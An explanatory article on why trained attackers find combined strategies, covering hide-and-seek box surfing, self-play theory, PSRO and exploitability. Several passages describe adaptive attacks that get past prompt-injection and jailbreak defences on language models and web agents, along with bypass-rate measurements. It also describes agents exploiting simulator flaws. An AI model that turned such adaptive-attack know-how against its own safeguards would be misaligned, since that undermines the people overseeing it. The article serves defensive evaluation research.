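# Emergent compound strategies in adversarial multi-agent training: why attackers find combinations that designers did not anticipate

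## What a compound strategy is and how to recognise one

In adversarial multi-agent training, a machine-learning program improves by trying to beat another program, which may be learning at the same time or may be fixed. Researchers use this training to produce strong players of games such as Go, to search for weaknesses in image classifiers and language models, and to make such systems harder to fool.

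*Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of a compound strategy from a hide-and-seek game in a physics simulator, where a team of hiders and a team of seekers learned against each other. The hiders learned to wall themselves in with boxes and to lock the ramps at the far edge of the play area, where the seekers could not use them to climb in. Much later in training, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb from the ramp onto the box, and ride the box to the shelter. They needed both objects because the locked ramp was too far from the shelter and they could not get onto the box without a ramp.

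People draw three claims from cases like this: trained attackers find strategies their designers did not expect, these strategies are combinations, and testing a defence against known attacks therefore gives little evidence of how it will handle new ones. Each claim needs its own evidence. An attacker could surprise its designers with a single new move. The third claim also treats the first two as the reason such tests are uninformative, but a list of known attacks could mislead simply because it is out of date.

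### Learning against an opponent

In *self-play*, an agent learns by playing against current or past copies of itself. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) explain in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* that self-play is appealing because the opponent is always about the right strength, and because an agent that learns to exploit its own errors has to correct them next time. *Autocurriculum* is their term for the sequence of new challenges that learning agents create for each other by adapting.

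A *best response* is the strategy that does best against a given opponent strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, paper is the best response to an opponent who always plays rock, but it loses every round to one who always plays scissors. *Exploitability* is how much a strategy loses, compared with optimal play, to an opponent who plays a best response to it. Always playing rock loses every round to paper, so it has the highest exploitability possible in this game. Choosing each move at random with equal probability breaks even on average against any opponent, so its exploitability is zero.

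When an attacker trains against a *frozen victim*, the victim's parameters stay fixed and only the attacker adapts. The training amounts to a search for a best response to that one victim. It produces an *adversarial policy*, an agent that beats this particular opponent but may be poor at the game in general. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used a similar setup against defended language models. One language model proposes an attack text, the defended system responds, a score measures how well the attack worked, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the attacker's weights while the defence stays fixed.

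*Adversarial training* uses attacks for the defender's benefit: the defender trains on them so that it learns to withstand them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, give the standard version for an image classifier:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{X}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^N}\ell(x+\delta;\,y;\,F_\theta)\Big]$$

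Here $x$ is an image from the training data $\mathcal{X}$, with $N$ pixel values, and $y$ is its correct label. $F_\theta$ is the classifier with weights $\theta$, and the loss $\ell$ measures how wrong its answer is. The attacker's change $\delta$ can shift each pixel value by at most $\epsilon$. The attacker chooses $\delta$ to maximise the loss (the inner maximum), and the defender chooses $\theta$ to minimise the resulting loss (the outer minimum). In practice, developers approximate the inner maximum with a specific attack, and the defender learns to withstand the changes that attack finds.

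A defence trained against a weak stand-in for real attackers can be much less robust than it appears. One defence that Athalye and colleagues examined recoded each pixel value as a row of ones and zeros, which removes the gradient, the slope information that most attacks on classifiers use. Its designers trained the classifier on an attack they had devised and reported 80% accuracy on attacked images. Athalye and colleagues used a smooth approximation of the recoding wherever they needed a gradient, and accuracy fell to 30%. A classifier with ordinary adversarial training and no recoding kept about 50% accuracy.

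### Fixed tests and adaptive attacks

The attack that brought the figure down to 30% was *adaptive*, meaning someone designed it against the specific defence under test. Athalye and colleagues ask that the attacker know the completed defence, use that knowledge, and be limited only by the threat model, the stated assumptions about what an attacker can see and do. *Static evaluation* instead tests a defence against a fixed list of known attacks. The recoding case also shows that a defence can look far stronger than it is even when no compound strategy is needed to break it, since the new attack was a repaired version of a standard one.

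An adaptive attacker does not need to know everything about a defence. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tests defences for AI systems that browse websites on a user's behalf, and compares attackers who adapt to a defence with attackers who do not. All of them know which website is involved, what the user has asked for and what the standard attack page looks like. Those who do not adapt use the standard page as it is. Those who adapt also know what the defence reads, how its prompts are worded and how it reaches a decision, though not its weights, and they rework the page to suit each defence.

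*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives a reason to expect the fixed list to do badly. Researchers tuned the existing attacks on existing defences, so those attacks may fail against a new defence even if that defence is weak. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) still considers non-adaptive attacks useful as a baseline measure of vulnerability.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much evidence a fixed test provides when it finds no failures. Suppose a model misbehaves on either 1% or 0.5% of prompts. If 520 prompts produce no failure, the odds that the rate is 1% are multiplied by $(0.99/0.995)^{520}$, which reduces them to about 7% of what they were. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result only reduces the odds of the higher rate to 77% of what they were. A test of this size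 therefore provides strong evidence about common failures but very little about rare ones.

The calculation assumes approximately independent trials at a constant rate. Kaur adds that the test inputs must represent the inputs in deployment, and that robustness must extend beyond the tested examples. An attacker who picks inputs after studying the defence tries to violate those conditions, so a test with no failures is better evidence about ordinary use than about a new attack.

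### Three forms of combination

A *compound strategy* combines two or more components and succeeds where each component alone fails or does much worse. A *component* is a single move, technique or perturbation that an attacker can use alone and a tester can test alone.

In a sequence, one step creates the condition for the next. A close parallel in software security is the "chain", which MITRE's *Chains and Composites*, part of a public catalogue of software weaknesses, defines as two or more linked weaknesses in which one puts the next into a vulnerable condition. For example, a program miscalculates how much memory it needs, reserves too little, and later writes past the end of it. The order matters, and a tester who examines only the second step may never see the condition that makes it work.

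In a simultaneous combination, all the parts must be present at the same time. The same catalogue calls this a "composite", and MITRE notes that removing any one of the weaknesses eliminates or sharply reduces the risk. This suggests testing for a compound strategy by removing one component at a time and checking whether the strategy still works. The result will not always be clear, because MITRE also allows for weaknesses that change a composite's character without being essential to it. The catalogue describes flaws in programs, so it provides useful terms but no evidence about trained attackers.

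Different attackers can also carry out different components. One might hold a defender's attention while another acts. In the hide-and-seek experiment, the defenders divided the labour. Baker and colleagues found that teams of two and three hiders locked 25% and 36% more boxes in the preparation phase than a single hider did, although each hider locked fewer on average. Such teamwork can become a compound strategy when success depends on reaching a threshold. If one loose box is enough to let the seekers in, a team that locks every box in time succeeds where a smaller team fails.

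Many combinations are not compound strategies. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) paired individually harmless add-on "skills" for AI agents and produced eight kinds of harmful behaviour. But many pairs with matching capabilities did nothing until the experimenters refined the skills to work together, and refining both skills worked better than refining one.

### The test for an interaction effect

An *interaction effect* is the success of a combination beyond what trying its components one after the other would achieve. To find it one needs an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts, or of targets, on which an attack achieves its aim. Take some invented numbers: attack A succeeds 2% of the time and attack B 3%. An attacker who tries both independently fails only if both fail, so the chance of at least one success is

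$$1-(1-0.02)(1-0.03) = 1-0.98\times 0.97 \approx 4.9\%.$$

The success rate of A and B together should be compared with the rate when they are tried in turn. Here, a joint rate of 60% would show that the combination achieves something that A and B do not achieve in turn, while a joint rate of 5% would leave no added effect to explain.

Pharmacologists call the same formula Bliss independence and use it to judge whether two drugs reinforce each other. *An Introduction to Terminology and Methodology of Chemical Synergy* describes Bliss's own example, in which an organism is exposed to two poisons that do not interact and may attack different vital systems.

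The independence assumption may be wrong, because the targets that fall to A may be the same weak ones that fall to B. *Drug Combinations* accounts for this with a correlation $r$ between the two susceptibilities. If $a$ is the rate of the stronger agent and $b$ that of the weaker, the baseline becomes $a + b(1-a)(1-r)$. With perfect correlation, the weaker attack adds nothing, and the baseline in the invented example drops to 3%. If A and B never succeed on the same target, the rates add up to 5%. This is the highest possible baseline, so a combined rate of 60% exceeds the baseline however the successes overlap. Strong attacks are harder to judge. Two attacks that each succeed half the time could cover anything from 50% to 100% of targets between them, and the only way to find out is to run both on the same targets and count how many fall to at least one.

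*ASCII Attack* (2026) gives an estimate of this kind for language models. Its own attack succeeds at an average rate of 62.6% over 88 pairings of a topic with a model. An attacker who can run three different attacks and keep whichever works reaches 77.0%. The extra 14.4 percentage points matter to a defender because hardening a model against one of the three attacks leaves the others open. But the attacks were not merged into a single attempt, so the gain comes from wider coverage, and perhaps partly from having three tries. The baseline is meant to subtract this kind of gain.

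An interaction effect in a table may also have been assumed rather than measured. In *AttackEval*, Wang (2026) gives a 97.6% bypass rate for a pair of techniques for planting instructions in text that a language model processes. Tested separately against the strongest defence, with 25 prompts each, the techniques got past the filter 76% and 44% of the time. The independence formula combines these rates into 86.6%. Wang added the other 11 points as a "synergy bonus", based on how well the techniques seemed to complement each other. The 97.6% is therefore no evidence that the attacks interact.

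### Why the number of attempts must match

An attack with a chance $p$ per try succeeds at least once in $K$ independent tries with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published comparison in which one method had a success rate of 89% and the other 31%. The first method had 392 sampled responses per harmful request to choose from, and the second had one. At a 1% chance per response, 392 responses give a 98% chance of at least one success. In the invented example, 46 tries of A alone would succeed about 60% of the time. A combined rate of 60% is therefore informative only if the combination and its components had comparable numbers of tries.

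Simply repeating a request can rival an attack technique. Chouldechova and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B Chat, an older language model, 160 supposedly harmful requests 50 times each, with no attack technique and at a setting that makes responses more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best attack in the study that supplied the requests scored 88%, though that study used a different judge.

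The gain from repetition depends on how the chance of success varies across targets. If A's 2% means that one target in fifty always falls and the rest never do, repeating A gains nothing. It is therefore sounder to run the repetitions than to trust the formula. *Analysis of drug combinations* describes a similar case in pharmacology. A simulated dose of either drug has a 25% effect, and Bliss independence predicts just under 44% for the two together, but doubling the dose of either drug alone gives 91%. A mixture with a 50% effect would count as synergy under Bliss independence and still be much worse than doubling the dose of either drug.

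Scoring errors can also look like an interaction. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case where two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and an automatic judge is right 80% of the time on each. The judge overcounts successes on one system and undercounts them on the other, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%. If combined attacks provoke stranger responses than single ones, and the judge mistakes strange responses for successes, the results will show an interaction where none exists.

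### What "unanticipated" can mean

A strategy is unanticipated in the strictest sense when it contradicts an expectation the designers recorded. Baker and colleagues write that they had believed the defence against ramps would be the last stage, so the seekers' ride on the box went against a definite prediction. This sense is also the easiest to check when the expectation was written down.

A strategy may instead be new to human experts. Leibo and colleagues mention AlphaZero, a self-play program whose chess games include sacrifices for positional advantage that surprised people and later influenced professional play. The program's designers may have had no view about sacrifices. A strategy can also surprise a system's designers but already be familiar to specialists in another field.

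The strategy may also merely be absent from the test list. Nasr and colleagues tested two defences that rely on how the developer words or arranges the prompt. A benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Yet they stress that existing attack ideas, carefully applied, were enough, and they describe the approach in one successful text as a common technique. Results like this strongly support the claim that static evaluation misleads, but they do little to show that trained attackers come up with things their designers could not have expected.

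### Compound strategy or software fault?

A compound strategy differs from a simple bug, which is all a sceptic might say the seekers found. With a simple bug, a single software error causes the problem, and correcting that error fixes it. In the purest compound strategy, every component behaves as its designers intended, and only the combined effect is unwanted.

The ride on the box is both a simulator exploit and a compound strategy. The simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were not touching the ground, so a seeker standing on a box could grip it and move it. Baker and colleagues list this among "small inaccuracies in the design of the environment". But the seekers still needed the ramp to get onto the box. Correcting the simulator would stop the ride, and so does locking the loose boxes before building the shelter, as the hiders learned to do.

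## Why learning opponents produce new combinations: the theory

In the hide-and-seek game, the seekers could use a ramp beside the shelter, so they had no reason to ride a box until the hiders locked the ramps out of reach. Leibo and colleagues build a general theory on changes of this kind. They offer it as a hypothesis about innovation wherever individuals adapt to each other, whether in nature, human society or machine learning. The theory is not specifically about combinations, but it gives a reason why a learner would drop a simple strategy that used to work and take up a more complicated one.

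### How one player's change becomes the other's problem

Leibo and colleagues begin with a one-player version of Go. The player places black stones on a 19-by-19 grid and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge with stones, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. Adding a second player with white stones produces the real game. White's stones block black's territory, so black's best move depends on what white does.

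A player in such a game has to learn to make *strategic choices*, which are decisions whose value depends on what the others do, such as whether to cooperate. It also has to learn an *implementation policy*, which carries out a choice as a sequence of elementary actions. For example, a seeker that makes the strategic choice to enter the shelter from above still has to learn how to push, climb and steer.

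The theory concerns how one player's strategy affects what the other has to learn. Suppose both of a learner's options earn the same reward against the opponent's current strategy, so the learner has no reason to prefer either. If the opponent switches to a strategy against which one option earns more, the learner now has something to learn, although its own abilities and the rules haven't changed. Leibo and colleagues call this an *exogenous challenge*, meaning a change from outside the learner that alters how its current policy compares with the alternatives.

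An agent can reach new situations without deliberately exploring. Reinforcement-learning agents usually trade off exploitation, which means doing what currently seems best, against exploration, which means trying something else in case it turns out better. In what Leibo and colleagues call "exploration by exploitation", the agent only pursues the highest reward it knows how to get, but it still ends up in new situations because the opponent keeps changing which behaviour earns that reward. Once the agent has learned its new best response, the opponent has a reason to change again.

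This loop produces something new when it pushes a learner out of a *local optimum*, a strategy that no small change improves even though a better one exists. A learner is likely to get stuck at a local optimum before it reaches a compound strategy. Adding one component to a working strategy may make it worse until the other component is in place, so a learner that is doing well isn't rewarded for adding the first.

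### When the sequence of challenges stalls

The loop can also run forever without producing anything new. In rock-paper-scissors, each player adapts by switching to the move that beats the other's, and soon they are back where they began. Leibo and colleagues note that the details of execution may differ each round while the underlying challenges repeat.

Forgetting can also create a cycle. If an agent can no longer beat its earlier versions, strategies that had disappeared can succeed again. Successful self-play systems therefore tend to train agents against many varied past copies as well as the latest one.

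A learner also has to produce a behaviour at least occasionally before it can improve it. Leibo and colleagues point out that more complex behaviours are less likely to arise by chance, and that the problem becomes exponentially worse when several agents have to find a solution together.

Changing opponents might help a learner find combinations by letting it learn each skill separately. Suppose each of two skills requires three exact moves in a row, with ten options for each move. Random play produces a given skill about once in 1,000 attempts, and both in succession about once in a million. A learner that needs the first skill against one opponent and the second against the next will find each after about 1,000 attempts, and can then try them together. It loses this advantage if it forgets the first skill while learning the second.

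### A worked example

In this example, an attacker can use component A, component B, or the combination AB. The defender starts with defence D0 and can switch to D1, which counters A, or to D2, which counters both A and B when each is used alone. The table gives invented attack success rates.

| Attack | D0 | D1 | D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| AB | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

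Against D0, the attacker's best response is A. When the defender switches to D1, the best response becomes B, and when the defender switches to D2, it becomes the combination AB. AB was available from the start and never improved, but the attacker adopts it only when the defender has countered both A and B.

AB also shows an interaction effect against D2, where it succeeds 50% of the time. Trying A and B in turn would succeed at most 20% of the time, even if the two never succeeded in the same cases.

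A tester who tries only A and B on D2 will report a success rate of 10%, which is correct for those two attacks, but the worst case is 50%. A and B are natural choices for the test because they beat the earlier defences. However, D2 was shaped by those same attacks, so it is most likely to withstand them.

The order of events depends on the success rates. AB does worse than A against D0 and worse than B against D1, as might happen if the two components compete for a limited number of moves. If AB had succeeded 95% of the time against every defence, the attacker would have preferred it from the start. The defender could also have gone straight from D0 to D2, since D1 and D2 both limit A to 10% success. The attacker would then have moved to AB without using B.

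If we add a defence D3, against which A succeeds 60% of the time and B and AB each succeed 10% of the time, D3 becomes the defender's best response to AB. The attacker's best response to D3 is A. The defender then returns to D1, the attacker returns to B, and the sequence repeats. The players might not reach AB in every cycle, because D2 and D3 are equally good against B, and if the defender answers B with D3, the attacker goes straight back to A.

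### Exploitability in the example

Exploitability makes it possible to compare these defences. Let $u(d,a)$ be the success rate of attack $a$ against defence $d$, and let the defender choose at random among several defences if it wishes, with fixed probabilities. Such a random choice is a *mixed strategy*. The exploitability of $d$ is

$$e(d)=\max_a u(d,a)-v,\qquad v=\min_{d'}\max_a u(d',a).$$

The first term is the success rate of the best response to $d$. The value $v$ is the lowest worst-case rate that any defence, mixed or not, can achieve.

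With only D0, D1 and D2 available, $v$ is 0.5, and the three defences have exploitabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0. D2 is therefore optimal, but it still fails half the time against AB. Zero exploitability means that the defender has no option with a better worst case, and this can be true even if all the options are poor.

D3 helps the defender if the attacker cannot see which defence it faces. A defender that uses D2 with probability 5/9 and D3 with probability 4/9 holds A and AB to about 32% each, and B to 10%. The value $v$ falls to 0.32, and D2 alone now has an exploitability of 0.18. The attacker's optimal mixture is A with probability 4/9 and AB with probability 5/9. The two mixtures form a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

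For any number of players, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, use the measure

$$\text{NashConv}(\sigma)=\sum_i \Big[\max_{\sigma_i'}u_i(\sigma_i',\sigma_{-i})-u_i(\sigma)\Big].$$

Here $\sigma$ lists every player's strategy, $\sigma_{-i}$ lists every strategy except player $i$'s, and $u_i$ is player $i$'s expected reward. Each bracket is the amount one player could gain by switching to a best response while the others keep their strategies. The sum is zero at a Nash equilibrium. When two players have directly opposed interests, the sum equals their exploitabilities added together.

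Researchers can calculate these maxima exactly only in small games. In large games, they train an attacker and treat its success as an estimate of the worst case. The estimate can be too low, because a better attacker may exist, but it can't be too high. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) warns that reinforcement learning is not guaranteed to find a high-quality best response, especially in complex tasks.

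### The double-oracle method

Two players who each respond only to the other's latest strategy will repeat the cycle in the example indefinitely. The *double-oracle* method avoids this by keeping the old strategies. *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) introduced the method for a robot that must reach a goal while an adversary places hidden sensors to detect it.

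In their problem, the adversary places two sensors among 100 possible positions, which gives 4,950 possible pairs. Being seen by both sensors at once is no worse for the robot than being seen by one, so the best position for the second sensor depends on the first, and the adversary has to choose them as a combination. Storing the consequences of every pair would take too much memory. The double-oracle method avoids this because it needs only a procedure, the "oracle", that computes a best response when needed.

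The method starts with a few strategies for each player and solves the *restricted game*, in which the players may use only those strategies. For each player, it then finds the best response to the other's equilibrium mixture among all possible strategies. It adds these responses to the restricted game and repeats until neither player can do better with a new strategy.

In the worked example, the method starts from A and D0 and breaks ties in favour of the lower-numbered defence. It adds D1, B, D2, AB and D3, in that order, then reaches the mixtures given above and stops. Because A stays in the restricted game, any proposed defence has to cope with it, so the defender no longer forgets A when responding to AB.

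Double oracle had to add every strategy in the example before it stopped. Lanctot and colleagues note that the same happens in rock-paper-scissors, and that in the worst case the method has to add every strategy in the game. They also cite evidence that in many games the equilibrium uses only a small share of the strategies.

### Learning the best responses

*Policy-Space Response Oracles*, or PSRO, is Lanctot and colleagues' extension of double oracle to games where nobody can compute an exact best response. Each strategy is now a complete policy, such as a neural network that chooses every move. PSRO begins with a policy that acts at random and then repeats these steps:

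1. Play the stored policies against each other and record the average results in a payoff table.
2. Use the table to calculate how often each player should use each stored policy.
3. For each player, train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn with those frequencies.
4. Add the new policies to the store.

The opponents do not learn during step 3, so training the new policy is an ordinary single-agent learning problem. The frequencies in step 2 determine the kind of training. If only the newest opponent is used, each player responds to the other's last strategy. Equal frequencies give *fictitious play*, in which a player responds to the opponent's whole history. Equilibrium frequencies give double oracle with learned responses.

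Lanctot and colleagues designed PSRO partly because agents that train together adapt too closely to each other. They trained pairs of agents to play a laser-tag game in several runs that differed only in their random starting values, then matched agents from different runs. On the smallest map, the new pairs earned 34.2% less reward on average than pairs that had trained together, and on the largest map they earned 71.7% less. A practical variant of PSRO reduced these losses to 5.5% and 15.0%. In two other games that required little coordination, ordinary training caused almost no such loss.

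Doing well against particular opponents is also different from being hard to exploit. In a simplified form of poker, PSRO and its variant earned more against a set of fixed opponents than neural fictitious self-play, an earlier method, but the earlier method eventually became less exploitable. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that their method may trade some precision in approaching the equilibrium for an ability to adapt to varied play.

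PSRO requires a lot of computation because every new policy has to play the stored ones. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies these simulated games as the largest part of that computation. PSRO is also used in settings that its theory does not cover. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) notes that PSRO's guarantees centre on two players with directly opposed interests and do not hold beyond that case.

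### What cycles do to learning

*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) shows that any game of the kind it studies is the sum of two parts. In the *transitive* part, each agent $v$ has a rating $f(v)$, and the result of a match between $v$ and $w$ is $f(v)-f(w)$. In the *cyclic* part, every agent's wins against some opponents balance its losses against others, as in rock-paper-scissors. Self-play relies on the assumption that an agent that beats the latest version has also become better against all earlier ones, which is true in a transitive game but false in a cyclic one.

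Cycles also make it risky to discard strategies that look useless. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that an agent that seems inferior to others may belong to a cycle that is only partly visible. In the worked example, when the defender has used only D0 and D1, B succeeds 70% of the time against each, and AB only 50%. A developer who saw these results would have good reason to drop AB from the collection, even though AB becomes the best attack at the next step.

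Their remedy is to grow a varied population. They measure its variety by how strongly its best members exploit one another:

$$d=\sum_{i,j}p_i\,p_j\,\max(0,A_{ij}).$$

$A_{ij}$ is the result for agent $i$ against agent $j$, and $p_i$ is agent $i$'s share of the equilibrium mixture. A population in which one agent beats all the others scores 0. A population of rock, paper and scissors scores 1/3 if a win is worth 1. An agent outside the equilibrium mixture adds nothing to the score, so being different from the other agents is not enough to raise it.

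To increase this variety, Balduzzi and colleagues train each agent in the equilibrium mixture against the opponents that it already beats or ties with. Training an agent against the opponents that beat it makes the population more alike. For example, rock that trains against paper becomes more like scissors. They tested the method on Colonel Blotto, in which each player divides ten coins among three areas and wins an area by placing more coins there than the opponent. The method produced a stronger population than equilibrium-weighted PSRO, equally weighted PSRO or self-play. Its weakness, which matters for attackers, is that training can fill the population with narrow specialists if every agent has some flaw that no other agent shares.

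In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, with height representing skill and width the number of cycles at that skill level. In this picture, cycles are rare among very weak players, abundant among middling ones and rare again among the strongest.

"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies, each of which beats the next, though the construction is artificial. Each strategy uses its early stones to signal an identification number. The players then look up the two numbers in a prearranged table of who beats whom, and the designated loser resigns. The table can hold any pattern of wins and losses, including a very long cycle. The proof shows that the rules of Go allow such cycles, but a program that tries to win would have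 no reason to play this way.

The evidence for the spinning-top shape comes from sampled play. Czarnecki and colleagues generated about 1,000 agents per game, mostly by varying how far a search program looks ahead, and found the shape in all the real games they examined. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) finds it in online chess records, and *JiangJun* (2023) in more than 10,000 games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

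The shape affects how many opponents a learner needs. In Czarnecki and colleagues' simulations, small populations cycled through strategies. Above a critical size, training reached the strongest strategies in almost every experiment. A learner near the top should need fewer opponents because there are fewer styles of play left to cover. To widen the population used to train AlphaStar, a StarCraft program, its developers added agents trained to exploit the others. There is no simple way to find the critical size without searching the whole game.

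If contests between attackers and defenders had this shape, defenders would face fewer surprises as they grew stronger. But some games lack this shape, and these contests may be among them. In Blotto, the number of strategies a player must mix keeps growing with skill. An attacker that spreads limited effort over several weak points may be playing a game closer to Blotto than to Go. Both theories also assume that the two players have the same options. Czarnecki and colleagues restore this symmetry in games like chess by having everyone play both sides, but a language model's defender does not normally also attack it.

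### How many combinations are there?

A tester's list of single attacks also leaves most combinations untried for a purely arithmetical reason. With 20 components, the number of ordered sequences of one, two or three different components is

$$20+(20\times19)+(20\times19\times18)=7{,}240.$$

Twenty components can form 7,240 ordered sequences of one to three steps if no component repeats. Testing each component alone covers 20 of these sequences, or 0.3%, and adding every ordered pair raises the coverage to 5.5%. Allowing a fourth step increases the total to 123,520. If order does not matter, the total for up to three steps drops to 1,350, and the single tests cover 1.5%. Testers can run fewer trials by using covering arrays, which are sets of tests that pack many small combinations into each trial.

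Most of these sequences may be useless. Two components may have nothing to do with each other, or the second may undo the first. A tester who has covered 0.3% of the sequences could therefore have covered nearly all of the dangerous ones. The count measures how many sequences remain untested, but it doesn't measure how many of those would work.

How an attacker searches also matters. Suppose only 7 of the 7,220 sequences with more than one component succeed. An attacker who tries them in random order needs about 900 attempts on average to find the first. That takes about 15 minutes if each attempt takes a second on a computer, but it is impractical if each one requires a day of work or alerts the defender.

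### What a learner needs to find the useful ones

Partial reward can greatly shorten the search. Suppose there are 20 components and only one sequence of three different components works. If each correct step raises the reward, a learner can test all 20 in the first place, keep the best, then test the remaining 19 in the second and 18 in the third, for a total of at most 57 tests. If only the complete sequence is rewarded, the learner may have to try all 6,840 possible sequences.

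Such rewards are rare for compound strategies because their components achieve little or nothing alone. The reward therefore has to register progress that falls short of success. *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs* (Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco, 2026) describes a team of StarCraft agents with a win rate of 0%. The agents had learned to gain an advantage in numbers but then wasted it against a single remaining enemy. A model that analysed videos of the matches recommended more training on the same task, and the win rate rose to about 80%. Rewards for intermediate achievements can also mislead. Pantè and colleagues note that a reward for eliminating opponents does not always favour winning strategies.

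The search also has to consider components jointly. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) trains agents with MAESTRO, which chooses both an opponent and an environment for each round. It looks for pairs with high *regret*, the gap between the agent's result and the best result it could have had. MAESTRO keeps a separate collection of difficult environments for each opponent. A system that picked the hardest opponent on average and the hardest environment on average could miss a pair that is harder still. An attacker that ranks its components by how well they do alone could also miss a stronger pair, because A and B would both rank at the bottom against D2.

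The range of opponents a learner meets determines which components it can combine. In the worked example, an attacker that only ever meets D0 becomes good at A and has no use for anything else. One that meets D2 from the start has to discover both components while each earns almost nothing. An attacker that meets D0 and D1 first reaches D2 with both skills, provided its training maintains them. Lanctot and colleagues do something similar in PSRO by giving every stored policy a minimum chance of being the opponent, including those that the equilibrium would leave out.

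## Experiments in simulated games: hide-and-seek and its successors

The worked example above used invented success rates. Baker and colleagues' hide-and-seek game provides a real sequence of strategies and counter-strategies.

### The rules

A match has one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine boxes, two ramps and a random arrangement of walls and rooms. It lasts 240 time steps. The seekers cannot move during the first 40% of the match, the preparation phase, so the hiders have time to run away or rearrange the objects. Agents can move, grab nearby objects and lock objects in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

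After the preparation phase, at every step, each hider receives a reward of 1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite reward. Agents lose 10 points if they go too far outside an 18-metre square. No part of the reward depends on boxes or ramps, so agents have a reason to use them only if doing so affects who can see whom.

### Six phases of play

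Baker and colleagues tracked the agents' behaviour over three independent training runs. At first, the hiders ran away and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million episodes (complete matches), the hiders were building shelters by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers were dragging ramps to the shelters and jumping in. Ten million episodes later, the hiders had learned to take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before building their shelters.

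After a total of about 380 million episodes, the seekers began riding boxes, which Baker and colleagues call "box surfing". The hiders responded by locking every box before building their shelter.

The hiders therefore needed about 10 million episodes to counter the ramps, and the seekers needed about 270 million to get around that counter. This is probably because the hiders already knew how to move and lock objects, while the seekers had to discover a sequence of actions that brought little reward until its last step. Someone who stopped the training at 300 million episodes would have seen only four phases. The fourth would have lasted 190 million episodes by then, so they could reasonably have concluded that the agents had nothing left to learn.

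Baker and colleagues could not tell from the reward when a new phase had begun. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to lock the boxes, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock them all. The researchers therefore measured how far the agents moved the objects and how many they locked. Box surfing only slightly increased the measured box movement, so a tester who did not watch the matches could easily have missed it.

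### How well documented is the surprise?

OpenAI, where Baker and colleagues did the work, says that the agents found some strategies "we did not know our environment supported", and Baker told Quanta Magazine that the team had not expected box surfing. Both statements support the researchers' account that they had expected ramp defence to be the last phase.

The researchers made all these statements after seeing the results. A prediction published before training would be stronger evidence, especially since a surprise makes a result more interesting to report. But their expectation was specific and concerned an environment they had built themselves.

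The researchers now expect no further phases, because they think this environment allows only a limited range of strategies. They may be right, but they had also thought the sequence would end after four phases.

### Box surfing as a combination

Box surfing has two components, the ramp and the box. The rule that lets agents move themselves while off the ground is better described as a condition, because it applies to everything the agents do and a seeker cannot choose to leave it out.

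Locking the ramps stopped the seekers from moving them, but it still left a ramp to climb and a loose box to ride, the two components of box surfing. Baker and colleagues also trained agents in a simpler "quadrant" environment, which had one ramp that nobody could lock, two boxes and a single room to hide in. There the hiders pulled the ramp into the room and blocked the doors with the boxes. This defence worked as well as locking at preventing seekers from pushing a ramp against a wall, but it also denied them both components of box surfing, and the sequence of strategies ended at ramp defence.

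The hiders' final defence was close to a test of removing one component, because the seekers could no longer reach the shelter once the hiders had locked all the boxes. The geometry implies that the seekers also needed the ramp. This is good evidence that box surfing is a compound strategy. However, Baker and colleagues do not give a success rate for it, or for seekers restricted to one of the two objects, so readers cannot calculate the size of the interaction effect.

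### Was it a fault in the simulator?

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes box surfing as exploiting a bug, and also describes an earlier exploit in the same project. The first versions of the playground had no boundary, so the hiders always won by running away forever. After the researchers fixed this, the agents started to use the objects.

Running away needed only one omission in the design and one simple behaviour, whereas box surfing also required the ramp and the box. A designer who checked only the movement rule might have considered it harmless, since it helps a seeker get over a wall only if the seeker is already on top of a box.

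The fault matters more when people use the case to predict what will happen elsewhere. The case shows that agents can learn to exploit an inaccuracy that the designers had overlooked or thought unimportant. Real boxes do not slide when someone standing on them pushes forward, so whether the seekers would have found a way in under accurate physics remains unknown.

### A second surprise, without the fault

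Baker and colleagues also wrongly predicted what would happen in a game in which three hiders had to protect 50 pellets of food from two seekers. The hiders had seven long boxes and 100 time steps to prepare. The researchers expected them to build a large fort around as much of the food as possible. Instead, the hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner and walled them in with boxes. Two hiders pushed while the third followed at a distance, ready to bring a box once the other two were out of the way.

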